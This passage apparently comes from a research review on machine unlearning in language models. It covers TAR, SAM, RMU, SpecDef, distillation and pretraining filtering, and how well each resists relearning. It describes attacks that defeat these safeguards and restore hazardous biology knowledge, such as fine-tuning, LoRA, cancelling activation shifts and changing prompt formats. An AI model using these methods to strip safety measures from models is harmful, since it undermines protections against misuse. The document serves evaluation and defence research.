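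The forgotten sets in these tests were small and the questions followed regular patterns, which made the search easier than it might be for a real model. But other work has found similar traces. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested four methods on 258 models and identified members of the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. They note that this works even when the knowledge itself can't be retrieved.

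Unlearning also leaves traces outside the forgotten topic. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether a model had undergone unlearning, and the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time even on answers to unrelated questions. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. A perfect gate would leave unrelated answers unchanged, so the gates that unlearning creates must be imperfect. Chen and colleagues could also tell from a model's outputs whether a given text belonged to the forget set.

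### Telling a gate from removal

Shankar and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting. A topic-dependent gate may only suppress the behaviour. To test whether the model still has the knowledge, researchers can try to disable the gate without teaching the model anything about the topic.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an early analysis, found that RMU mostly floods the activations with "junk" when the context is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. The rest remained inaccessible, which the researchers attributed to a deeper mechanism.

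In a similar test, Dang and colleagues later cancelled the shift that RMU had caused in the model's activations. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, compared with 64.5% for the original model. When they measured the shift on cybersecurity texts instead, cancelling it still raised the biology score to 61.2%, recovering 91% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Cybersecurity texts contain no answers to biology questions, and the edit only removed something from the activations, so the answers must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

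Retraining gave similar results. Retraining on cybersecurity texts alone also restored biology knowledge, and the reverse was true for biology texts. This avoids the problem of added information that Feng and colleagues raised. It also suggests that the two topics shared much of the same gate.

If such a test recovers nothing, the knowledge may be gone or it may be suppressed by a separate inhibitor. Checking this in layered unlearning would require retraining the model on half of A and testing it on the other half, using facts that cannot be inferred from each other. If A has its own inhibitor, retraining should disable it, and the model should recover the other half much faster than a model that never knew A could learn it. The published experiments do not settle this because they always retrained on whole parts and tested on different ones.

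Researchers can also look for the gate. Like a novice, a model that has neither the knowledge nor a gate should make plausible guesses about the topic, ignore a forgotten word in an unrelated question, and be able to answer from a passage that contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit-broken models failed the last of these checks. Failing any of them suggests a gate, but passing them all is weak evidence of removal, because training with noise made models both less sensitive to forgotten words and easier to retrain.

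## Hardening unlearned models against fine-tuning

A little fine-tuning can restore knowledge that unlearning has hidden but not removed, so some developers train their models to resist it. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjust the weights until the simulated attack recovers little. The best-known method of this kind, tampering attack resistance (TAR), kept accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge close to guessing level in its developers' tests. When other researchers repeated those tests with small changes, the models recovered most of the knowledge.

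### Rehearsing an attack with TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. It works as follows:

1. The developer first unlearns the topic in an ordinary way. As in RMU, this pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random directions, but each token has its own direction.
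2. The developer copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At several points along the way, the developer measures how the copy responds to hazardous text that was not part of the fine-tuning.
4. The developer calculates which change to the copy's weights would make the attack less successful, and applies that change to the original weights.
5. The same update includes a retain term to preserve other abilities. The developer then discards the copy and starts again, for 750 rounds in all.

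The objective is

min over θ of [ λ₁ E L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ R(θ) ]

where attack(θ) stands for the weights that an attacker who starts from θ ends up with. L is high when the attack has succeeded, E averages over the simulated attacks, R is the retain term, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The problem is nested because attack(θ) is itself the result of training. An exact solution would have to track how each change in θ alters all 64 steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, so that a slope measured at the end of the attack also applies at the start. The average also makes TAR more lenient than the usual adversarial objective, which takes the worst attack.

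Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L that rewards uncertainty in the attacked model's next-token predictions. Ideally, the attacked model assigns equal probability to all 128,256 possible next tokens when given hazardous text. They found that the more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

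A model never trained on biology would still predict common words in the usual places, and fine-tuning on biology would soon improve its predictions. But in one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token. TAR therefore trains models to resist learning, which they can do whether or not they still contain the knowledge.

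The table compares the attacks simulated during training for biology with those in the original tests.

| | Training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 6 | 26 |
| Steps | 64 | 500 |
| Text | Two hazardous collections, or harmless text combined with hazardous text | Also an unseen hazardous collection and harmless text alone |
| Learning rates | 2 | 3 |
| Optimizers | 1 | 4 |
| Weights changed | All | All, or a small added set (LoRA) |

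### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3 8B. In the next table, the scores after fine-tuning are averages over all the test attacks, and the recovered shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Topic | Original model | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | TAR, before and after fine-tuning | Recovered share, RMU and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 0.86, 0.17 |
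| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 0.91, −0.07 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 0.75, 0.22 |

By this measure TAR came much closer to removal than RMU did. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU's other subjects by 10.6 points on average.

One of the paper's control experiments suggests that TAR's low scores after attacks don't come from removing knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR without the initial unlearning in step 1, the model scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before any attack, so it plainly still had some of the knowledge. After the attacks, its average score was 35.5%, almost the same as for full TAR. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at questions it could previously answer. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR kept the hazardous score low, the attacked model did badly on other subjects too. The rehearsals seem to have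 produced weights that fine-tuning damages, so the attacked model would score low whether or not it still had the knowledge.

### The re-evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released TAR models. They first reran three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code but shuffling the training examples differently each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on hazardous biology. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, a recovered share of at least 0.75.

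Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that partly explains the difference. Their original test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in training. After they fixed this, TAR still gave consistent protection for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the order. They revised their paper's claim from resistance for up to 5,000 steps to resistance for hundreds.

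Qi and colleagues then tried other modest changes. Fine-tuning with a widely used program recovered the knowledge more reliably than the original code did, and a slightly different training schedule recovered it consistently. LoRA, which the rehearsals had not included, also largely defeated TAR. The original paper had reported this weakness, but LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in the paper's first version, so it barely affected the average. Twenty of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology collection. An average over so many similar attacks is a poor measure of the worst case, which matters most when an attacker can choose the method.

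In an earlier release of the TAR model, the knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning. Changing the prompt format and the way answers were read raised its score from about 25% to more than 45%. The developers traced this to biology text accidentally included in the retain data. Retraining fixed the problem, but the new model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama.

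The loss curves suggest why TAR worked in some runs. The first steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model before it could recover the hazardous knowledge. In runs that stayed stable, the loss fell smoothly and the model's score on hazardous knowledge rose. TAR's protection may therefore depend largely on instability at the start of fine-tuning.

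### The argument from unrehearsed attacks

Changing the order of the fine-tuning examples or using a different fine-tuning program adds no biological information. Yet some of these runs left the model near guessing level, while others brought it close to its original score. If TAR had removed the knowledge, each attack should have recovered only as much as the text itself can teach. The simplest explanation is that the knowledge was still in the weights, and TAR had blocked only the ways of recovering it that were rehearsed in training.

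This argument has a gap, because most of the attacks used a large amount of hazardous text. TAR could have both removed the knowledge and made the model hard to teach. A successful attack would then have overcome that resistance and taught the model the material from scratch.

Another test by Qi and colleagues makes that unlikely. They fine-tuned the TAR model only on the retain set, which covers knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and this too largely restored its score on hazardous biology. The retain set includes general biology, so it may have taught the model something, but hardly enough to answer detailed questions on a topic its compilers had tried to filter out. Qi and colleagues conclude that methods like TAR should not be described as making a model forget.

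Fine-tuning on harmless text does not always bring the blocked knowledge back. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Economics is much farther from the blocked topic than general biology is, and this fine-tuning was also gentler.

The clearest test of how far the rehearsals generalise comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, who trained one version of TAR without rehearsing attacks that combine harmless and hazardous text. Attacks of that type raised its hazardous score to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% for the version that had rehearsed them. Adding these rehearsals also lowered the average score over all 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two attacks of that type could account for only a small part of this drop, so rehearsing one type of attack also helped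 against others. The improvement suggests that the first version still had the knowledge, because another rehearsal should have made little difference if the knowledge were already gone.

When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack used in training from 8 steps to 64, the model also withstood more steps of real fine-tuning. They present this as a way to increase robustness by using more computing power. The result is also consistent with training that makes the knowledge inaccessible to the simulated attack but still recoverable by a longer one.

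### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the 64 simulated steps with one small change to the weights. They use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that other researchers developed to help models perform well on new data. Applied to unlearning, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λ R(θ) ]

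where F is high when the model still shows the forgotten knowledge, δ is a change to the weights and ρ is its largest allowed size. Over such a short distance F is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change points directly uphill:

δ = ρ ∇F / ‖∇F‖

This change raises F by about ρ‖∇F‖. Each training step temporarily adds δ to the weights, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. PAM, the repair method for backdoored image classifiers, does the same but takes its temporary step towards the backdoored model.

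SAM favours weights where F is low and the surrounding slopes are gentle, so the first steps of relearning have little effect. But F can also be flat around a model that has kept the knowledge. Suppose the toy model with an output gate has output y = σ(g)a, where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and unlearning lowers y. At g = −10 and a = 1, the output is about 0.00005, and so are its slopes with respect to g and a. Small changes to either hardly affect the output, even though the feature a is still at full strength.

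Fan and colleagues tested SAM on Zephyr-7B. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions after unlearning and after one pass of fine-tuning on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
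| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

The untreated Zephyr model scored 62.5% in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. With that score as the baseline, the recovered share for NPO with SAM was 0.11 after 20 examples, 0.66 after 40 and 0.79 after 60. Without SAM it was 0.47, 0.96 and 1.01. The NPO models with and without SAM started from the same score, so this comparison avoids the problem that made LAT's relearning results hard to interpret. SAM clearly slowed relearning, but its advantage was largest after 20 examples, when the weights had changed least, and small weight changes are what SAM trains the model to resist.

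SAM helped RMU much less. RMU changes only three layers. Fan and colleagues applied SAM's temporary changes to the first seven, but an attacker can retrain all 32. The model became more resistant as they extended the temporary changes to more layers. Random changes to the weights also gave some protection. They held NPO to 50% after 40 examples, the same as SAM, but SAM did better in the other tests.

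NPO with SAM also recovered less than plain NPO after fine-tuning on text that SAM had not used (news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews). The gain was modest on passages from the Harry Potter books. Neither version reproduced any of the original wording after unlearning, but relearning brought back 68% of the original score for plain NPO and 59% for NPO with SAM.

### Newer tests

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared TAR, SAM and other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model at five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on hazardous biology. The table gives the range of step counts over the four higher rates. For models that had not reached 60% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, it also gives the score at that point.

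| Model | Steps to 60%, higher rates | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 10–30 | 60% after 93 steps |
| RMU | 23–40 | 56% |
| NPO | 40–66 | 51% |
| NPO + SAM | 43–73 | 46% |
| TAR | 66–126 | 31% |

At the lowest rate, TAR still appeared to work. At every other rate it failed within about 130 steps, although it took three to seven times as many steps to fail as the model without unlearning. Adding SAM to NPO delayed failure by at most seven steps at three of the four higher rates and by 17 at the other, where the results varied a lot between runs. Fan and colleagues had tested brief relearning, in which a delay can look like lasting protection. TAR had held up better against the attacks of Che and colleagues, so even independent tests of the same method can give different results.

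Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, SpecDef, that removes no knowledge. It rescales some of the weights and compensates in a neighbouring layer, so the model's outputs barely change. Suppose an output is the product uv. Replacing u = 1 and v = 1 with u = 1,000 and v = 0.001 leaves the product at 1. But with a squared loss, the curvature with respect to v is u², which rises from 1 to 1,000,000. Gradient descent on v is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest usable rate falls by a factor of a million.

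SpecDef was also tested on a model that had already been unlearned with another method. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score above 60% in 20 to 120 steps. With strong enough rescaling, every fine-tuning attempt at the five learning rates made the model break down, and its score stayed below 20%. An ordinary relearning test would have counted this as removal, even though the model had the same knowledge and gave the same answers as before the rescaling.

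Some defences work by slowing fine-tuning down. Rosati and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these methods, an attacker who understands the defence can make fine-tuning fast again with a proportionate increase in the size of the model.

A relearning test can also exaggerate how much knowledge remained after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked many unlearned models with the same budget and found that those with the best scores beforehand recovered the most. One Zephyr model treated with gradient ascent regained 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Fine-tuning had partly repaired the general damage from unlearning, so the gain was not simply a return of the targeted knowledge. Because TAR also damages general ability, some of its recovered score may reflect the same kind of repair.

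More recent papers report better results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares models with nearly the same score after unlearning and tests them on facts that the relearning data did not contain. Models unlearned with its method still recovered less on both datasets, so the method's advantage does not come from a lower starting point. In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported a score of 36% for a hardened Zephyr model after relearning from 60 examples. Plain NPO reached 63% in the same test, and NPO with SAM had reached 55% in a similar test by Fan and colleagues. However, the relearning examples came from the same forget set as the unlearning data, so the result does not show that the protection extends to other kinds of attack.

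Hardened refusals have fared no better under a wider search for attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including versions trained with TAR and LAT to refuse harmful requests, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched over 40 configurations of each. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while preserving at least 90% of the model's general ability. Refusal training does not try to remove knowledge, so these results don't show whether unlearning can remove it. They illustrate how much the result depends on the attacker's freedom to search.

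*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards against fine-tuning leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, and that simpler attacks can still extract it without fine-tuning.

### Whether delay is worth having

A defence can be useful without removing anything if it makes an attack take enough time and effort. Qi and colleagues compare this with safes, some of which are rated only to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can plan around such a rating because it specifies the tools and the time. Qi and colleagues ask developers of hardened models to be equally specific about the attacks they have tested.

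The case for hardening is strongest when fine-tuning would restore the unlearned knowledge by accident. A company that adapts an open model to economics could restore its knowledge of dangerous biology without meaning to, and TAR seems to prevent that. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish accidental misuse, which slower fine-tuning helps prevent, from attacks by a determined adversary, against which the guarantees are limited.

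The published delays are small for a determined attacker. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average. Even after a sevenfold increase in steps, the attack takes only about a hundred steps, which is a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a comparable model from scratch. The attack also has to succeed only once, because anyone who recovers the knowledge can share the resulting weights. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually circumvent tamper resistance, and that developers cannot take back an open model after its safeguards fail.

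## Comparison with models that never had the knowledge

When an unlearned model's score rises during fine-tuning, the model may be recovering hidden knowledge or learning it anew. A slow rise may mean that the knowledge was removed, or only that hardening has made the model difficult to teach. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a *reference model*, which is a comparable model that trained without the forget data and then gets the same fine-tuning. If the unlearned model has no head start over the reference, then unlearning has removed the knowledge, as far as the test can detect. Deeb and Roger criticise ordinary measurements of relearning time for lacking this baseline. Without it, researchers can't tell, for example, whether 50 steps is a short time for a model to regain its score.

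### Relearning curves

An extension of the earlier toy model shows what to expect. Suppose 100 facts share one output gate, so that fact i has the output yᵢ = g·aᵢ, and fine-tuning minimises ½ Σ (1 − yᵢ)². In a model that suppresses the facts, every feature aᵢ is 1 and the gate g is 0. In the reference, the gate is open at g = 1 and every feature is 0. For simplicity, let fine-tuning change only the gate in the suppressed model and only the features in the reference. All 100 facts push the gate open, but each feature gets a push from just one fact. With very small steps, the outputs after training time t are

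suppressed: y = 1 − e^(−100t)

reference: y = 1 − e^(−t)

| Training time t | Suppressed | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% |

If a model had really lost the facts, its scores during fine-tuning would follow the same curve as those of a model that never had them. When the facts are only hidden, the two curves differ most at the start and almost meet at the end, so researchers who measure only the final score can miss the difference. Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning separates the models more reliably, because restoring access to the hidden knowledge brings those facts back too.

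If the model's curve is below the reference's, training has made it harder for the model to learn, as TAR seems to do. For a fair comparison, the reference would need the same hardening.

### Matching the reference's answers is not enough

Unlearning usually aims for a model that behaves like the reference. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model does this almost perfectly. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two were nearly identical.

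When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference at every learning rate. They got the same result with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the reference's probabilities. It gave the same answers as the bilingual model but learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The bilingual model's head start therefore came from its starting weights, not from the copied answers. Its training had matched the reference's outputs as closely as any loss computed only on outputs could require, but still left the Korean in place.

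It is risky to judge unlearning by how closely a model's answers resemble a retrained model's. The method in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.99 out of 1 on TOFU's measure of that resemblance. In a separate test, where the forgotten topics were real people, indirect questions still brought out information about them 20% of the time, down from 64% before unlearning. Some of the 20% may be guesswork from clues in the questions, because the test did not include a comparison model that had never learned about these people. Mahmood and colleagues say their method weakens the internal representation and do not claim that it deletes it.

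### Tests that supply none of the answers

Developers of large models rarely have a reference model that never had the knowledge, but they can choose a test that such a model would be bound to fail. Deeb and Roger did this by retraining the unlearned model on some facts and testing it on others. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the retraining restored most of the accuracy.

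The results differed for the random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but it fell below 35% with gradient difference and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The control that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2%, so if the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce.

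Two fairly simple methods may therefore have removed these facts. But Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, could make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked whether having to preserve other abilities was the only reason the methods failed. Even when they ran RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates. The retain term therefore does not explain why the dates were not deleted.

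In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B with methods that add little or no information about the topic. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. They included a model trained with DPO to refuse such questions, because refusal training is not expected to remove knowledge.

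| Method | After unlearning or refusal training | Highest score without further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% |
| DPO (refusals) | 27.9% | 50.7% |

The RMU model regained everything, so by this measure unlearning was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO held up better, but further training on text without the hazardous material fully restored all three models. Comparing them with a model that had never learned the answers would add little here, because such a model could hardly have found them in these tests.

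### Looking for knowledge in the activations

Three studies from 2026 looked for retained knowledge inside the model. How much their results show about removal depends largely on what the researchers used in place of a model that never had the knowledge.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, first showed mathematically how a model can hide knowledge from its own output. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations R by a matrix W to give every possible token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the forgotten answer S shifts the activations along a direction that raises all scores equally, the output reveals nothing about it. They proved two bounds:

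information about S in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

information about S in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the average shift that S causes along that direction, and N(μ) measures how widely the shift varies from answer to answer. The random noise along the direction has variance τ², and ε measures how uneven the effect on the scores is. When ε = 0, the output contains no information about the answer. If N(μ) is 15 times τ², the activations still hold at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, enough to pick one of four equally likely options. The proof shows that a model can hide knowledge this way, but not that unlearning produces such models.

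To test real models, they trained a separate decoder on each layer's activations to write out the forgotten answers, using 80% of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, news articles and WMDP biology, the decoders usually recovered more than the models' own answers revealed. In one example, an NPO model gave 2004 as the year of an event in a news story, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders also recovered a lot from RMU, which had looked secure against simple probes.

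The decoder experiments did not include a model that had never seen the forget set. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so a decoder has probably seen most of those authors in its own training. Some of what it "recovers" may come from that training rather than from the model being tested. The comparison would be easy to add for TOFU, where retraining a model without the forget set is practical.

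Reisizadeh and colleagues then used the decoders in training. Their method, PARS, penalises a model for whatever decoders at four layers can extract, and keeps improving the decoders as the model changes. Relearning is the more independent check, because training did not act on it. On news articles, the score for reproducing forgotten text was 56.3 before unlearning. PARS cut it to 0.9, and relearning raised it to 26.8, a recovered share of 0.47. NPO with SAM went from 0 to 41.3, a share of 0.73. (The paper's text says that PARS reduces the relearned score by 61% relative to SAM, but its own table implies 35%.)

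This is a better result than Song and colleagues got by penalising J-Access, which made recovery more complete. A decoder that adapts may leave fewer easy ways to lower the penalty than a fixed check does. On TOFU, however, the advantage disappeared after relearning. PARS had lowered the score to 13.0 and NPO to 18.6, but both models scored 20.4 afterwards. PARS seems to have hidden the TOFU answers better than NPO did, without making them harder to relearn.

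Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They took a model pretrained on a large general image collection, fine-tuned it on ten kinds of picture and made it forget one of them, such as birds. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, let them find the features most specific to birds. They moved each of these features in the unlearned model towards its value in the original:

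restored feature = unlearned value + α (original value − unlearned value)

Jang and colleagues then let the remaining layers classify the image. Several methods had cut accuracy on birds to 0%, and restoration brought it back to nearly 100%. But restoration also raised the accuracy of a model that had been fine-tuned again from the pretrained checkpoint without any birds, from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6% depending on the layer. They attribute this to features inherited from pretraining.

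That model was therefore a valid reference for the fine-tuning data, but not for knowledge of birds. A high restoration score can mean that unlearning failed, or that the model already had knowledge of birds before fine-tuning. Anyone unlearning a fine-tuned language model could run into the same problem.

The restored values also come from the original model, which had recognised the bird. With α = 1 they would equal the original's values, but the experiments used α = 10, which goes far beyond that. So the test shows that the later layers still respond to bird features, but not whether the earlier layers still compute them. One method, which resets some layers, scored 0% after restoration, possibly because the reset layers no longer respond to these features.

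Peleg and colleagues needed a case where a model really lacked the knowledge, but they didn't have the resources to train a reference model. They instead used TOFU's invented authors, whom no pretrained model can know anything about. They took a model's activations for a question about a topic, subtracted its activations for the same question with the names disguised, and looked at the direction of the difference. Different questions about a topic should give similar directions if the model knows the topic, and scattered ones if it doesn't.

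In all ten models tested, the directions scattered much less for Harry Potter than for the invented authors, with an average gap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence that the measure separates a famous topic from a fictitious one, but weaker evidence about unlearning, because a model whose training data lacked only the Harry Potter books would still know about boarding schools and wizards.

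After unlearning, the measures predicted recovery only moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5. Models with more scattered activations recovered less when the researchers put examples in the prompt, but by other measures of scatter, more scattered models recovered more under two other kinds of attack. Scattered activations are therefore not a general sign of removal. The measures were more useful for showing that an output score was misleading. After gradient ascent, one Llama model's outputs had no measurable overlap with the answers it was meant to forget, but two of the measures had barely changed from their values before unlearning.

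### Copying the unlearned model into fresh weights

The model with random starting weights in the Korean experiment suggests a way to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is an unlearned model whose gate is shut, its outputs show no sign of the knowledge behind the gate. A student that starts from random weights doesn't have that knowledge, and matching the teacher's outputs doesn't require learning it. The teacher only has to suppress the knowledge, which existing methods do well.

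Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In every case the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some students were nearly as slow as the reference. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still answered 6.8% of the forgotten problems and only 62% of the problems it was meant to retain. The teacher trained with the uncertainty method answered 1.3% and 80%, respectively. A student copies its teacher's faults, and it can also learn knowledge that the teacher still shows.

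A student might even learn things that nobody can see in the outputs it is trained on. Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no German, yet models trained on them could learn to answer in German. The relearning curves are therefore better evidence of removal than the argument about gates.

The main cost is computing power, because the student has to learn everything again. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

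new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

They then trained the damaged model to recover the unlearned model's behaviour. With α = 0 the model is not damaged at all, and with α = β = 1 this training starts from random weights. Larger values of α slowed relearning, but the damage took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute to produce. Developers needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

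The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on WMDP with α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Relearning slowed in every comparison, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained too little, as they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

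### Giving each source its own neurons

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads each document's influence over weights that other documents also affect. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, changed the architecture so that developers know in advance where the model will store what it learns from each document. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In the part of each layer thought to store facts, 500 neurons are always active and another 8,000 are "sinks". Each article activates 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title.

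Nobody labels which facts belong to which article. The shared neurons are updated on every article, so updates from other articles keep disturbing anything they learn from just one. An article's sinks receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn its particular facts first. Once the model predicts a fact correctly, the loss no longer pushes the shared neurons to store it, and any trace there fades. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

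To unlearn an article, the developer stops switching on that article's sinks. The resulting model had lost and kept the same facts as a model retrained without the article, and the facts it kept included those the retrained model could infer from other articles. NPO and gradient ascent damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the target.

For the relearning test, they trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and a reference model on the web text alone. They then fine-tuned both on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. With its Harry Potter sinks turned off, the first model's loss curve closely followed the reference model's. Fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning in an ordinary model within 10 steps.

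However, the books were still in the weights during this test. Anyone with a copy of the model could switch the sinks back on, so switching them off only suppresses the knowledge. A model can evidently relearn like the reference without having lost the knowledge, if the test leaves out the weights that store it. Ghosal and colleagues only switched the sinks off in their experiments, though they point out that developers can make the change permanent by setting the sinks' weights to zero.

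Zeroing one article's sinks would also affect other articles, but only slightly, because any two articles share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks. However, each deletion zeroes 1.25% of the pool, so about 63% would be gone after 80 deletions. Permanent removal is therefore more practical for a few large sources than for thousands of separate requests. A company that keeps its weights private could leave the sinks in place and never switch them on.

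The architecture did not reduce general ability. It averaged 56.0% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But developers have to define the sources before training, and the method has no clear way to handle a later request that does not match the boundaries between them. Nobody has yet shown that it works in much larger models, or that the separation survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

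### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

If a model is never trained on the hazardous material, there is nothing to hide or erase. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, used in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

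The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times as much as the same model withstood with circuit breaking, with or without LAT. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute and damages other abilities. The filtered models lack a head start, so an attacker has to teach them this material as they would any new subject, but filtering does not make them resist learning in general. A longer attack could eventually succeed, and 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining.

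Circuit breaking did better than filtering in some tests, giving lower scores on multiple-choice questions and resisting prompts containing worked examples better. Attacks on the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but failed when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The attacks may therefore have improved the models' test-taking more than their knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to both kinds of attack.

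The researchers also trained filtered models on false biology, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. Even with false claims, text about biology may have helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

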